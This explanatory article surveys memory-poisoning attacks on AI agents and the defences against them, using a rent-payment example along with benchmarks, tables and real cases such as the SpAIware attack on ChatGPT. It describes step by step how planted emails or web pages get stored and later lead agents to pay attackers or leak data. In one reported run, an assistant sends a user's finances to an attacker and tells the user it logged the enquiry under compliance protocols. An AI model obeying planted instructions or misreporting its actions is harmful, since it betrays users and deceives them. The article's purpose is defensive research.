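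Users know what they want, but they seem to be bad at deciding it in advance. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some reviewed each action as it came up. Others first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the rule writers blocked 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, while those who reviewed every action blocked 60 per cent. The assistant proposed these actions itself, so the study doesn't measure resistance to attackers, but the participants fell far short of Progent's ideal reviewer.

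A model can easily write a policy for every request, and on AgentDojo it did this well. But it can misread the request, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile tool results may cause Progent to relax its rules when it updates them. If the agent has summarised a long session, the policy model may also be working from a summary instead of the user's own words (see *Whether the record of who said what survives summarising*).

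The most convincing designs involve all three. In *Trident* (2026), an administrator sets outer limits that nobody can exceed during a task. A model that never sees outside content writes narrower limits based on the request, and the user can approve individual calls beyond the model's limits but not beyond the administrator's. In the paper's example, which resembles attack B, a caterer's invoice arrives by email with an added line about new bank details. The administrator's rule allows payments only up to $5,000 and only to an account in the company's own record of that supplier. The email can influence which approved supplier gets paid, but it can't supply an account number.

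Trident refuses the payment to the new account without asking the user, whereas CaMeL would pause and let a user who believed the notice approve it. Given Yan's findings, Trident's refusal is a real advantage, though if the supplier really does change banks, somebody has to update the record before it can be paid. A private tenant has no administrator, but could get much the same protection by changing saved payees only outside the assistant.

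### Harm within the permissions

An attacker may need only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as a page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. It also doesn't cover attacks on the text of an answer, such as the planted diagnosis.

Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of email, where sending one message is fine but flooding an inbox is not. Several payments can likewise each stay within a limit but together exceed it. Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones. *Trident* addresses the problem with policies that track earlier calls, so a rule can allow one payment and then expire.

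For the rest, the defenders answer that the limits restrict how much can be lost, as a fixed payee and a cap do for the rent. That is a good answer when the agent's powers are narrow and the harm is financial. It is much weaker for an agent that operates a browser, which, as OpenAI notes, can take many of the same actions as its user, from sending money to deleting files. A rule that simply allows the agent to use the browser limits almost nothing. COBRA's finer limits on web requests help, but only on sites for which it has an approved description of the operations.

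Setting the limit also requires knowing what the task needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, a policy writer who hasn't read the email can't predict which actions to allow. A policy broad enough to allow whatever the manager might want probably also allows what an attacker wants.

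## How an injection survives in memory

Most of the defences described so far deal with text that an agent reads and acts on in the same session. An agent with a memory can act on text weeks after reading it.

Suppose that in March the user asks the rent assistant only to summarise the week's mail. The mail includes the forged notice from attack B, and the assistant saves a note that the landlord's account number has changed. In April the user starts a new session and asks the assistant to pay the rent. The assistant finds the account number in its notes, so it doesn't search the mailbox, and it pays the stranger. Attack A can work the same way, leaving much the same note in memory, if the hidden instruction tells the assistant to save the stranger's account as the one for the rent.

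### What agents remember, and how

The simplest memory is a list of facts. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe how ChatGPT's model calls a tool to save a short statement about the user, and every saved statement then enters the context of later conversations. Other assistants use a separate model to save facts. In Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an agent, this model selects facts from the conversation to store. A search later returns the entries closest in meaning to the user's new request.

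Some agents log past conversations and search them, or keep records of successful tasks and imitate them. Others keep instruction files. The agent HERMES loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. It also writes "skills", step-by-step procedures for tasks it predicts will recur.

Whatever the form, a planted item does harm only if the agent stores it, a later session recalls it, and the model then uses it:

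P(harm) = P(stored) × P(recalled | stored) × P(used | recalled)

The bar means "given that". Published attacks measure different parts of this product, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

In the rent example, the assistant has good reason to store the notice, since a landlord's new bank details are just what a helpful assistant should remember. The stored note is typically plain text with no reliable record of its origin. Recall depends on the wording if a search selects the entries. Such a search gives each text a single embedding and compares these vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. An attacker can write for the search. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model reword a planted memory m, without changing its meaning, to raise its average similarity to a set Q of requests the user might make:

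(1/|Q|) Σ cos(e(m), e(q)), summed over all q in Q

Here e is the embedding. A note that mentions paying the rent should score higher in April than one that only mentions a bank. The assistant then needs an account number, which it gets from its memory.

### Why defences built for tool results miss it

In March the notice arrived as a tool result, but in April its content returns as part of the system prompt or as background about the user. In HERMES, the instruction hierarchy would give a stranger's sentence the same rank as the developer's. StruQ and ASIDE protect only against text that the program marks as data. A fixed plan doesn't help if the planning model reads the memory first, because the plan then depends on untrusted text. Labels fail if the memory store discards them, since a system such as RTBAS treats unlabelled data as trusted and would let the April payment through. A rule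 that names the landlord's account still works, unless the policy writer took the account from the poisoned notes.

Timing is also a problem, as Pulipaka and colleagues point out, because a separate memory manager may save memories after the conversation, when a check on the agent's actions has already finished.

Filters do poorly against memory attacks for the same reason they do poorly against attack B. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four injection detectors on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts. It caught 84 per cent of the attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as an explicit command, but only 43 per cent of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks made it slightly worse.

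Judging each entry just before saving it is hard to do well. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a defence that used a model to help score the trustworthiness of each candidate memory. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave perfect scores to 82 entries, 54 of which were planted.

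### Four ways in, nine weaknesses, six attacks

Dash and colleagues also made the most systematic survey of how poison gets into memory. They distinguish four write channels:

- Outside text tells the agent to save something, and the agent obeys.
- The system prompt tells the agent to keep useful information, and the model decides that some outside text qualifies.
- The agent condenses a long session into memory, which is a form of compaction (see *Whether the record of who said what survives summarising*).
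- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable skill.

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where the rule about what to save is vague and the instructions for summarising don't distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones.

The remaining five are in the software around the model. After the decision to save an entry, the software saves it without checking it. Text from all sources shares one context. An attacker can pad a document until it triggers a summary, which ensures that the document is in the context when the summary is made. Nothing checks new skills either. An agent that refines its own skills treats every run without an error as confirmation, so it may build further steps on a planted skill.

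The researchers then tested six classes of attack on HERMES and another agent, OpenClaw, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases. A judge model first checks whether the planted content reached the memory. If it did, a new session with a related request tests whether the agent's answer or actions reflect it. In the table, "used" is the share of stored items that were reflected in the agent's answer or actions.

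| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used | HERMES, stored | HERMES, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | An instruction to save once the user says something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction | One claim repeated until a summary treats it as important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
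| Policy-conformant fact | A false fact that seems worth keeping | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | A made-up record of a successful task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Skill procedure | A harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but conditional commands affected later behaviour in about 9 per cent of all cases and explicit ones in about 8 per cent, calculated by multiplying the columns.

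The forged notice in attack B is a policy-conformant fact, a type that OpenClaw rarely stored and HERMES usually stored. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved memories into every session, whereas OpenClaw recalls a memory only when its model calls a search tool. HERMES's approach makes its memory useful over long tasks but also easier to poison. The tests used only one model, so the exact rates may not apply to others.

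### Attacks on real products

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and released it widely that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in it. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety rather than security.

In June he sent a complete demonstration, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user opened an untrusted page in ChatGPT's Mac app, the page planted a memory with instructions for ChatGPT to pass on everything said in later chats. In each of those chats, ChatGPT loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server and put the user's messages and its own replies in the image's web address. OpenAI had blocked this use of images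 on its website in December 2023, but the Mac app shipped without effective protection.

OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger published the attack on 20 September. The fix closed the route the attack used to send data out, but a web page could still write to the memory. Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories regularly.

Dash and colleagues list later cases in other companies' products. Rehberger reported one in Google's Gemini in 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported one in Amazon Bedrock the same year, and Microsoft's security researchers reported another in 2026.

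In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested live products with 25 attacks that had already worked in their laboratory, entering them by hand in each product's web interface. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, stored the planted memory in 24 cases, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Kimi K2.6 stored it in 22. Laboratory results of this kind evidently carry over to real products, but the test doesn't measure how often a new attack would work, because it used only attacks that had already succeeded.

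### What an attacker needs

MINJA needs only an ordinary user's account, provided the agent's users share one memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on several agents, including a medical one. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's records are now under patient B. The agent reasons that it should look up B instead, and stores the question with its answer. The attacker then repeats the process with ever shorter versions of the claim, until the stored question looks normal and only the answer contains the false link. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records as examples and looks up patient B. Across three agents, 98.2 per cent of attempts stored the attacker's reasoning in memory, and 76.8 per cent of later questions produced the result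 the attacker wanted.

MemoryGraft instead requires the agent to read a document and run the code in it, which is arguably a more serious weakness than the poisoned memory that results. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used such a document to build a memory of 100 ordinary task records and 10 harmful ones labelled as safe. For 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9 per cent) were harmful. The experiment did not measure what the agent did after retrieving them.

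*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one interaction to plant a message in memory, but the attacker must have the weights of the underlying model or a close relative. The first part of the message is full of common words on a chosen topic, so that searches find it. The second is a short string, optimised against the model, that triggers a fixed answer wherever it appears in a long context. On a memory system called MemoryOS, related requests recalled the message 46.5 per cent of the time on average. When it was recalled, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6 per cent of the time, for an overall success rate of 35.6 per cent. On MemGPT the overall rate was 18.1 per cent. Recall on MemoryOS was 61 per cent for the first related request but averaged 35 per cent over the first 50, as newer conversations competed with the planted one. Researchers have also used Trojan Hippo,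 which starts from a crafted email, to test defences (see *One rule for memory: keep untrusted content out, or restrict the sessions that recall it*).

The main reason to discount some of these figures may be that genuine memories compete with injected ones. MINJA's targets started with an empty or almost empty memory. Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on a medical agent running GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62 per cent of the time when the memory was empty. With six genuine memories, two of them about the same patient, the success rate fell to about 7 per cent. It rose to 38 per cent when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three.

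This study was small, with one pair of patients and two small models. Dong and colleagues had found a similar decline on one set of patient records, from 69 to 31 per cent as ordinary queries increased from 25 to 100, but little change on two other datasets. Genuine memories may also protect rent payments less well than patient records. A forged notice claims to replace the old account number, so a model could accept it without seeing any conflict with a year of correct payments.

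### Storing a memory and acting on it

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three steps separately. The results below are for memories meant to change an agent's actions. The first column shows the share of poisoned documents that led the model to save the planted memory. For the later steps, the researchers gave every model planted memories, so that even models that rarely saved them could be tested.

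| Model | Stored | Recalled for a related request | Used once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude seldom stored planted memories but used most of those it was given, so its low storage rate would be little help if they entered its memory some other way. The surrounding program also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. When a request was unrelated to a planted memory, that memory was recalled only 13 to 18 per cent of the time.

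The opposite pattern, in which a model stores an injected instruction but does not act on it, is harder to establish. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in simulated offices. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, and one document contained a false rule that copies of all outgoing email must go to an outside address. After two harmless sessions, the user asked the agent in the fourth to draft a status email. Seven models sent mail to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven others did so in fewer runs, but at least one.

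Three of the others, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually stored the attacker's address but never sent anything to it in 40 runs each. The user had only asked for a draft, and these models sent almost no email to anyone, so the result doesn't show that they recognised the rule as suspicious. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the message, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku in 6. The April request to pay the rent is like this second test because it asks for the action that the planted memory alters.

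The content of the saved note seems to have mattered a good deal. In the second test, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku saved the rule as a plain instruction in 17 of their 40 runs, and 11 of those runs ended with mail to the attacker. In the other 23, the memory contained a warning, a request to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address, and none of those runs sent mail to the attacker. Several Claude models that saved the address in the first test had also put it inside a security warning. A count of calls to the save tool would not have shown these differences. They also suggest that a note reading "an email claims the landlord has changed banks" would be safer in April than one that gives only the new number.

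## One rule for memory: keep untrusted content out, or restrict the sessions that recall it

A poisoned memory can read like any other fact, so a filter has little to detect. A coarse rule doesn't depend on the wording. It might stop the assistant from saving anything to memory after it has opened the mailbox, or from sending anything after it has recalled a note that came from the mailbox. Ordinary code can enforce either rule with one flag per session, and a developer can check that code in a few minutes. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) separates whether a text is dangerous from how far to trust it, and points out that the second question can have an answer when the first doesn't. There may be no way to tell that the landlord's notice in attack B is forged, but the program has a record that it came by email.

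It is also easy to predict what a coarse rule will block. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested several memory defences on harmless conversations. One defence, in which a model judged each recalled memory, withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of questions. A blind audit of 50 of these decisions found that the content justified only 2. A rule that blocked any text the user hadn't written blocked nothing, because the test treated every turn of the conversations as the user's own. That result is weak evidence of how much the rule would block in a mail assistant, which constantly reads other people's text.

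### An attack that waits

Das and colleagues (2026) measured both the protection and the drawbacks with Trojan Hippo Bench, a benchmark for an email assistant. The attacker can only send the user an email. The assistant reads it during an ordinary task, such as listing unread messages, and the email's content ends up in memory. Nothing more happens until the user mentions finance, health, tax, a legal matter or their identity, when the planted instruction leads the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker.

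In one recorded run, the email was disguised as a notice about the assistant's capabilities. When the user later asked for help with a start-up's finances, the assistant sent the company's cash balance, monthly spending and revenue to the attacker. It told the user it had logged the enquiry under compliance protocols.

The researchers gave the assistant one of four kinds of memory:

- A searchable history cuts past conversations into chunks of 512 characters and recalls the eight closest in meaning to the user's new message.
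- An explicit list works much like ChatGPT's saved memories.
- Mem0 recalls the ten most relevant of the facts it has extracted from earlier conversations.
- A sliding window keeps the full history in the context and drops the oldest text when it runs out of room.

They also developed new attacks against each defence instead of reusing a fixed set. A search program wrote candidate emails, tried them on the agent, and kept and varied the most successful ones for up to 40 rounds. They then tested the best email on four cases with different wording and names. Each reported success rate is an average over 60 runs (four cases, five topics and three repetitions).

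With no defence, the attack still worked after 100 harmless sessions. Its success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro was between 80 and 100 per cent, depending on the kind of memory. On GPT-5-mini it ranged from 15 per cent with the explicit list to 85 per cent with Mem0. Emails developed against GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in 70 per cent of runs with the searchable history.

Success rates did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions grew, but they depended heavily on the order of those sessions. When the researchers shuffled the sessions 20 times, the success rate with the searchable history had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so small differences between the figures below mean little.

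### Four rules

Das and colleagues tested two rules against the storage of planted text, one against its recall and one against its use:

| Rule | Step it targets | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Store only the user's messages | Storage | Tool results and the assistant's own replies never enter memory. |
| Store nothing after an untrusted read | Storage | Once the assistant has opened the inbox, the program ignores all attempts to save until the session ends. |
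| Cap the length of entries | Recall | No entry may exceed 80 characters, so the condition that triggers the attack and the instruction to send data may end up in separate entries. |
| Label entries and block sending | Use | A session that reads the inbox or recalls a tainted memory can't send email. |

The first rule doesn't suit the explicit list, because the model selects what to save there and an injected instruction could make it save the attacker's text.

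These results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable history. Both means measure how well the assistant did seven kinds of ordinary task with no attacker present.

| Rule | Attack success | Utility, arithmetic mean | Utility, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Store nothing after an untrusted read | 5% | 71% | 0% |
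| Cap the length of entries | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Label entries and block sending | 0% | 71% | 0% |

The length cap is the weakest rule because the search can find shorter attacks. On the explicit list, the attack success rate stayed at 85 per cent with the cap in place, even though the cap is less than a fifth of the average length of the successful attack emails the researchers sampled.

The first two rules should have kept the email out of memory, so the remaining 5 per cent, all from the finance cases, is odd. Gemini also leaked data in 5 per cent of runs when it had no memory, so some of these successes may not depend on memory.

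### Why the labels work

The fourth rule is a simple case of information-flow control with two labels, untainted and tainted. It has four parts:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent calls a tool that reads outsiders' text, or when it recalls a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. A new memory takes the session's label at the moment the agent writes it.
4. The program blocks every sending tool in a tainted session.

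Das and colleagues prove by contradiction that the attack can't succeed under this policy. Suppose the assistant reads the malicious email and saves the planted text in session 1, then emails the user's data to the attacker in session 2. Session 2 must be untainted, or the program would have blocked the outgoing email (part 4). But reading the inbox tainted session 1, so the planted memory is tainted too (parts 2 and 3). The instruction can affect session 2 only if the assistant recalls that memory, which would taint session 2 (part 1) and contradict the finding that it is untainted.

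The argument does not depend on the wording of the email or the behaviour of the model. It also holds for all four kinds of memory, and the measured success rate was zero for each on both models.

The proof assumes that labelling is complete. If a developer forgets to list a tool as a source of outsiders' text, a memory based on its results can enter the store without being marked as tainted. The proof also does not cover laundering, in which the agent gets tainted content into a memory marked as untainted, or hidden leaks through tool-call arguments.

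The policy restricts only sending, so a tainted memory can still enter the context and change what the assistant tells its user. The security company Radware demonstrated this on ChatGPT in *ZombieAgent* by altering a user's stored medical history so that the assistant gave harmful advice. Keeping outside text out of memory would also protect against this, which is one advantage of the first two rules over labels.

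### What each rule breaks

An average can hide the complete loss of one ability, which is why Das and colleagues report two means. The harmonic mean of the seven scores is

H = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

When the assistant stored only the user's messages, it scored 25 per cent on one kind of task and 100 per cent on the other six. The arithmetic mean is 625/7, or about 89 per cent. The harmonic mean is 7/(1/25 + 6/100), or 70 per cent, because the low score adds so much to the denominator. As any one score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the harmonic mean falls to zero, however good the other six are.

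The scores for each task, again for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable history, show what was lost:

| Task | No rule | Only user's messages | Nothing after untrusted read | Length cap | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact the user stated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall such a fact after about a million tokens of other text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own earlier suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
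| Remember something from a session that read the inbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Reply to an email with content the user supplies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using a memory from a session that read the inbox | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Reply by combining an email with facts from an earlier session | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The second and fourth rules use the same two means but break different tasks. Under the second, the assistant can answer mail but forgets whatever the user tells it after it opens the inbox. Under the fourth, it remembers everything, but once it has read the invitation it can't send even a reply the user dictates, such as "Sounds good, see you at 4pm".

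Two of these scores probably overstate how well the rules work. The labels should make it impossible to combine an email with remembered facts and then reply, and the researchers expected the policy to block this. The task still scored 100 per cent, so the test probably didn't depend on the email being sent.

The tests also probably understate how much many people would lose if an assistant stored only their messages. Under that rule, the assistant scored perfectly on both tasks that rely on memories from sessions involving the inbox, so the facts it needed, such as a budget the user had mentioned, must have been in the user's own messages. None of the seven tasks seems to require remembering something that only an email contained, such as a genuine change to the landlord's bank details. An assistant following this rule would never store that information.

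### The best rule depends on the work

Because the rules break different tasks, the best choice depends on how often each task comes up. Das and colleagues multiply the utility u of each task by its share w of the assistant's work and add up the results:

weighted utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₇u₇

They define three profiles. The four tasks that involve the mailbox make up 19 per cent of the work in the recall-focused profile, 40 per cent in the balanced one and 55 per cent in the email-heavy one. Applying those weights to the scores above gives:

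| Rule | Recall-focused | Balanced | Email-heavy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store only the user's messages | 86.5% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 5% |
| Store nothing after an untrusted read | 91.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 5% |
| Cap the length of entries | 94.3% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 30% |
| Label entries and block sending | 90.1% | 83.6% | 72.3% | 0% |

The researchers recommend storing nothing after an untrusted read for the recall-focused profile and storing only the user's messages for the other two. For the recall-focused profile, the choice is close. Labels reduce utility by one point more than storing nothing, but they provably reduce attack success to zero, so they seem the better choice for anyone with sensitive data.

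The weights are guesses. Das and colleagues tried to estimate them from a benchmark of memory questions and a study in which about 38 per cent of work emails received a reply. They gave up because neither source shows what people ask an assistant to do. A company with records of its own users' requests could estimate the weights from those instead.

### Rules in products, and the rent

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that an agent can write to its attached memory stores by default, so an injection could plant text that later sessions trust. It advises developers to make a store read-only if the agent doesn't need to change it, and the file system then rejects any writes. This works well for company standards or reference material, but it doesn't help an assistant that is supposed to learn from its work.

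OpenAI had a rule closer to the second one in the benchmark. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, which links it to a service such as Gmail, it could no longer use its memory in the same chat. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. A file the user shared could also make ChatGPT write to its memory, since the rule covered only connectors. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it that December. A label on the stored memory would have lasted into later chats and covered both orders, if shared files counted as untrusted.

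In the rent example, the first two rules would stop the assistant from saving the forged notice in March. But in April it would find no account number in its notes, search the mailbox again, and perhaps find the same notice. These rules prevent the attack from persisting in memory, but other defences must stop the original injection. The length cap would not stop attack B, because a landlord's name and an account number fit within 80 characters.

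The labels would block the April payment whether the account number came from memory or from the mailbox, as long as the developer treats payments like outgoing email. Because of label creep, they would also block a payment to the right account if the assistant had opened the mailbox to check the amount, and the user would have to make that payment by hand.

*AgentKernel* (2026) argues against labelling whole sessions because one excerpt from a web page would make even the preferences that the user stated in that session untrusted. It proposes labelling each memory according to the parts of the conversation that support it, so that those preferences stay trusted. This requires identifying those parts correctly, and an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between them. A session-wide label marks more memories as untrusted than necessary, but it doesn't depend on identifying which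 parts support each memory.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, reduce the rule's drawbacks in another way. Their agent may store untrusted content, but can use it only after a person or a checking model has confirmed the exact value. In their tests on Trojan Hippo, no attacks succeeded against this design. As with CaMeL, whoever confirms the landlord's new account number may still accept the forged notice as genuine.

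## Another rule for memory: keep the content, tie its authority to its origin

A label on a whole session can block even a payment to the landlord's saved account. A narrower rule restricts only the remembered claim. The assistant may keep the note about the landlord's new bank details, recall it and mention it to the user, but it can't pay the new account based on the note alone. It can still pay the saved account, because that payment doesn't depend on the note.

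An origin label records only which channel a memory came through, so it can't guarantee the memory is true, as *Utility Under Attack* points out. A stranger's email may be accurate, and the user may have typed the wrong account number.

### Can a defence recognise a poisoned memory?

Other researchers would rather find the poisoned memories, remove them, and let the agent use the rest freely. If that worked, a landlord's genuine change of bank would cause no trouble. They accept that inspecting memories one at a time works badly. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which model-based detectors missed 66 per cent of poisoned entries. A saved rule to put urgent-looking emails first, for example, seems sensible until a phishing email arrives. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise found that checks made when a memory is saved miss records that do harm only in combination or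 after a later trigger.

A-MemGuard therefore compares memories when the agent recalls them. For each request, it retrieves several related memories and has a model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, scores how far each chain departs from the others, and drops any memory whose score exceeds a threshold. It also saves the rejected chain as a lesson, and if the agent's next plan resembles a saved lesson, the agent has to revise the plan. Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95 per cent.

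The comparison assumes that most of the related memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the memory until forged entries form the majority. An agent that recalls only one memory has nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for its own tests, skipped the check in that case. In the rent example, the records of a year's correct payments might outweigh the forged notice, but they would also outweigh a genuine notice of a change of bank.

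Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look first at who wrote the recalled memories, when, and in which session. In their example, an agent recalls four entries to answer whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. A single writer added three of them within four seconds, in one session, and all three support the wrong answer. MemShield computes three numbers:

- Three of the six possible pairs of entries were written close together, which gives 3/6 = 0.50.
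- The four entries have only two writers, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.50.
- Three of the four entries share a session, which gives 3/4 = 0.75.

A weighted combination comes to 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch without calling a model. It calls one only when these numbers are inconclusive. On average, MemShield caught 99 per cent of poisoned batches, compared with 38 per cent for the model alone, and raised false alarms on 9.6 per cent of clean ones. When attackers varied the writer, the time and the session together, detection fell to 47 per cent. MemShield isn't designed to catch a single planted memory, such as the forged notice, because there are no other planted memories to match it with.

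Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, look for signs that a memory is pulling the agent away from its task. They observed that a model pays less attention to the user's original request as a task goes on, and that attention falls faster when poisoned memories are in the context. Their small classifier compares the model's internal state after each recalled memory with its state after the original request, and filters out memories that look poisoned. They also retested A-MemGuard. These are averages over four models on a set of reasoning questions:

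| Defence | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success, end to end | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 55.9% | 23 |
| Filter for improbable wording | 36.1% | 31.8% | 22 |
| A-MemGuard | 30.5% | 31.6% | 78 |
| MIND | 19.6% | 31.3% | 23 |

MIND did best at retrieval and was much faster than A-MemGuard, but end to end neither did noticeably better than the simple wording filter. MIND did better against MINJA, an attack it wasn't trained on, reducing successful injections from 49.7 to 4.3 per cent. It may still miss the forged notice, because an agent that pays the stranger as if paying the rent hasn't drifted from the user's request.

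### How a memory loses its origin

Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from as the agent writes it. But an agent's ordinary work can erase that record, which is called laundering. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways it can happen. In the rent example they might look like this:

- **Self-summary:** The assistant rewrites the notice as "The landlord's account number is now..." and saves the sentence as its own note.
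- **Echo through a trusted tool:** The assistant passes the notice to a document converter that the developer trusts, and the stranger's account number comes back as the output of a trusted tool.
- **Faked agreement:** The stranger sends three messages, supposedly from the landlord, a letting agent and a neighbour, all giving the same number. A system that counts matching sources treats this as confirmation.

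Filters have trouble with laundered memories because the rewritten text looks harmless. Louck had a model score memories for maliciousness and tested different thresholds for blocking them. The filter stopped every laundered attack only at a threshold that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest threshold that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

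Laundering can also happen without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's log of its own actions back into its history for three rounds. The model that maintained the agent's memory created 171 permission records that cited only this log, compared with 4 in a control run. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the rate of legitimate actions ended 14.3 points below the control.

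The usual remedy is to combine labels as information-flow control does, so that derived text gets no more authority than its least trusted source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) and *ClawMMU* (2026) apply versions of this rule to memory. The main difficulty is establishing which sources a summary drew on.

### MemLineage: trace what each memory came from

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) proposes a system that records which earlier memories each memory came from. The user, agent or tool that writes an entry signs both the entry and its trust label with a cryptographic key. An append-only log records every entry, so nobody can change a label or delete an entry unnoticed.

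A signature proves who wrote an entry, but not what the writer relied on. If the agent summarises a forged notice, the summary still carries the agent's valid signature. MemLineage therefore also links each new memory to the older entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the older entry influenced the new one. The new memory takes the worst label among the older entries whose link weight is above a threshold, τ. Before a sensitive action, a gate checks whether the memories behind it descend from outside content.

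The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. This keeps the trail but marks many harmless memories as untrusted. A second model can instead judge how much each entry mattered, which is more selective but may lose the trail. Ouyang and Hou illustrate this with a judge whose scores fall at each rewriting. The link created at step K has the weight

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

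With τ at 0.3, the first four links are strong enough and the fifth is not:

| Rewriting step, K | Link weight | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | yes |
| 4 | 0.31 | yes |
| 5 | 0.22 | no |

Suppose the assistant summarises the forged notice, merges the summary into a monthly digest, and keeps condensing the result. The "untrusted" label survives only if every link is above the threshold τ. Links weaken with each step, so the fifth version loses the label. By default, MemLineage treats a memory with no strong parent as trusted, and the stranger's account number can then justify a payment. Lowering τ to 0.1 would preserve the trail until the eighth step, but it would also mark more memories as untrusted. The researchers scripted the rate of decay, so the result doesn't show how fast a real judge would lose the trail.

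An attacker can also try to make the judge score a link too low, or get the agent to save a memory without recording its parent. The stricter settings Ouyang and Hou tested closed these gaps. But one of these settings refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent, so it would also block an instruction the user had saved directly.

In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three memory attacks, and the full system stopped all three. In live trials, GPT-5.3-Codex followed the planted memory in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

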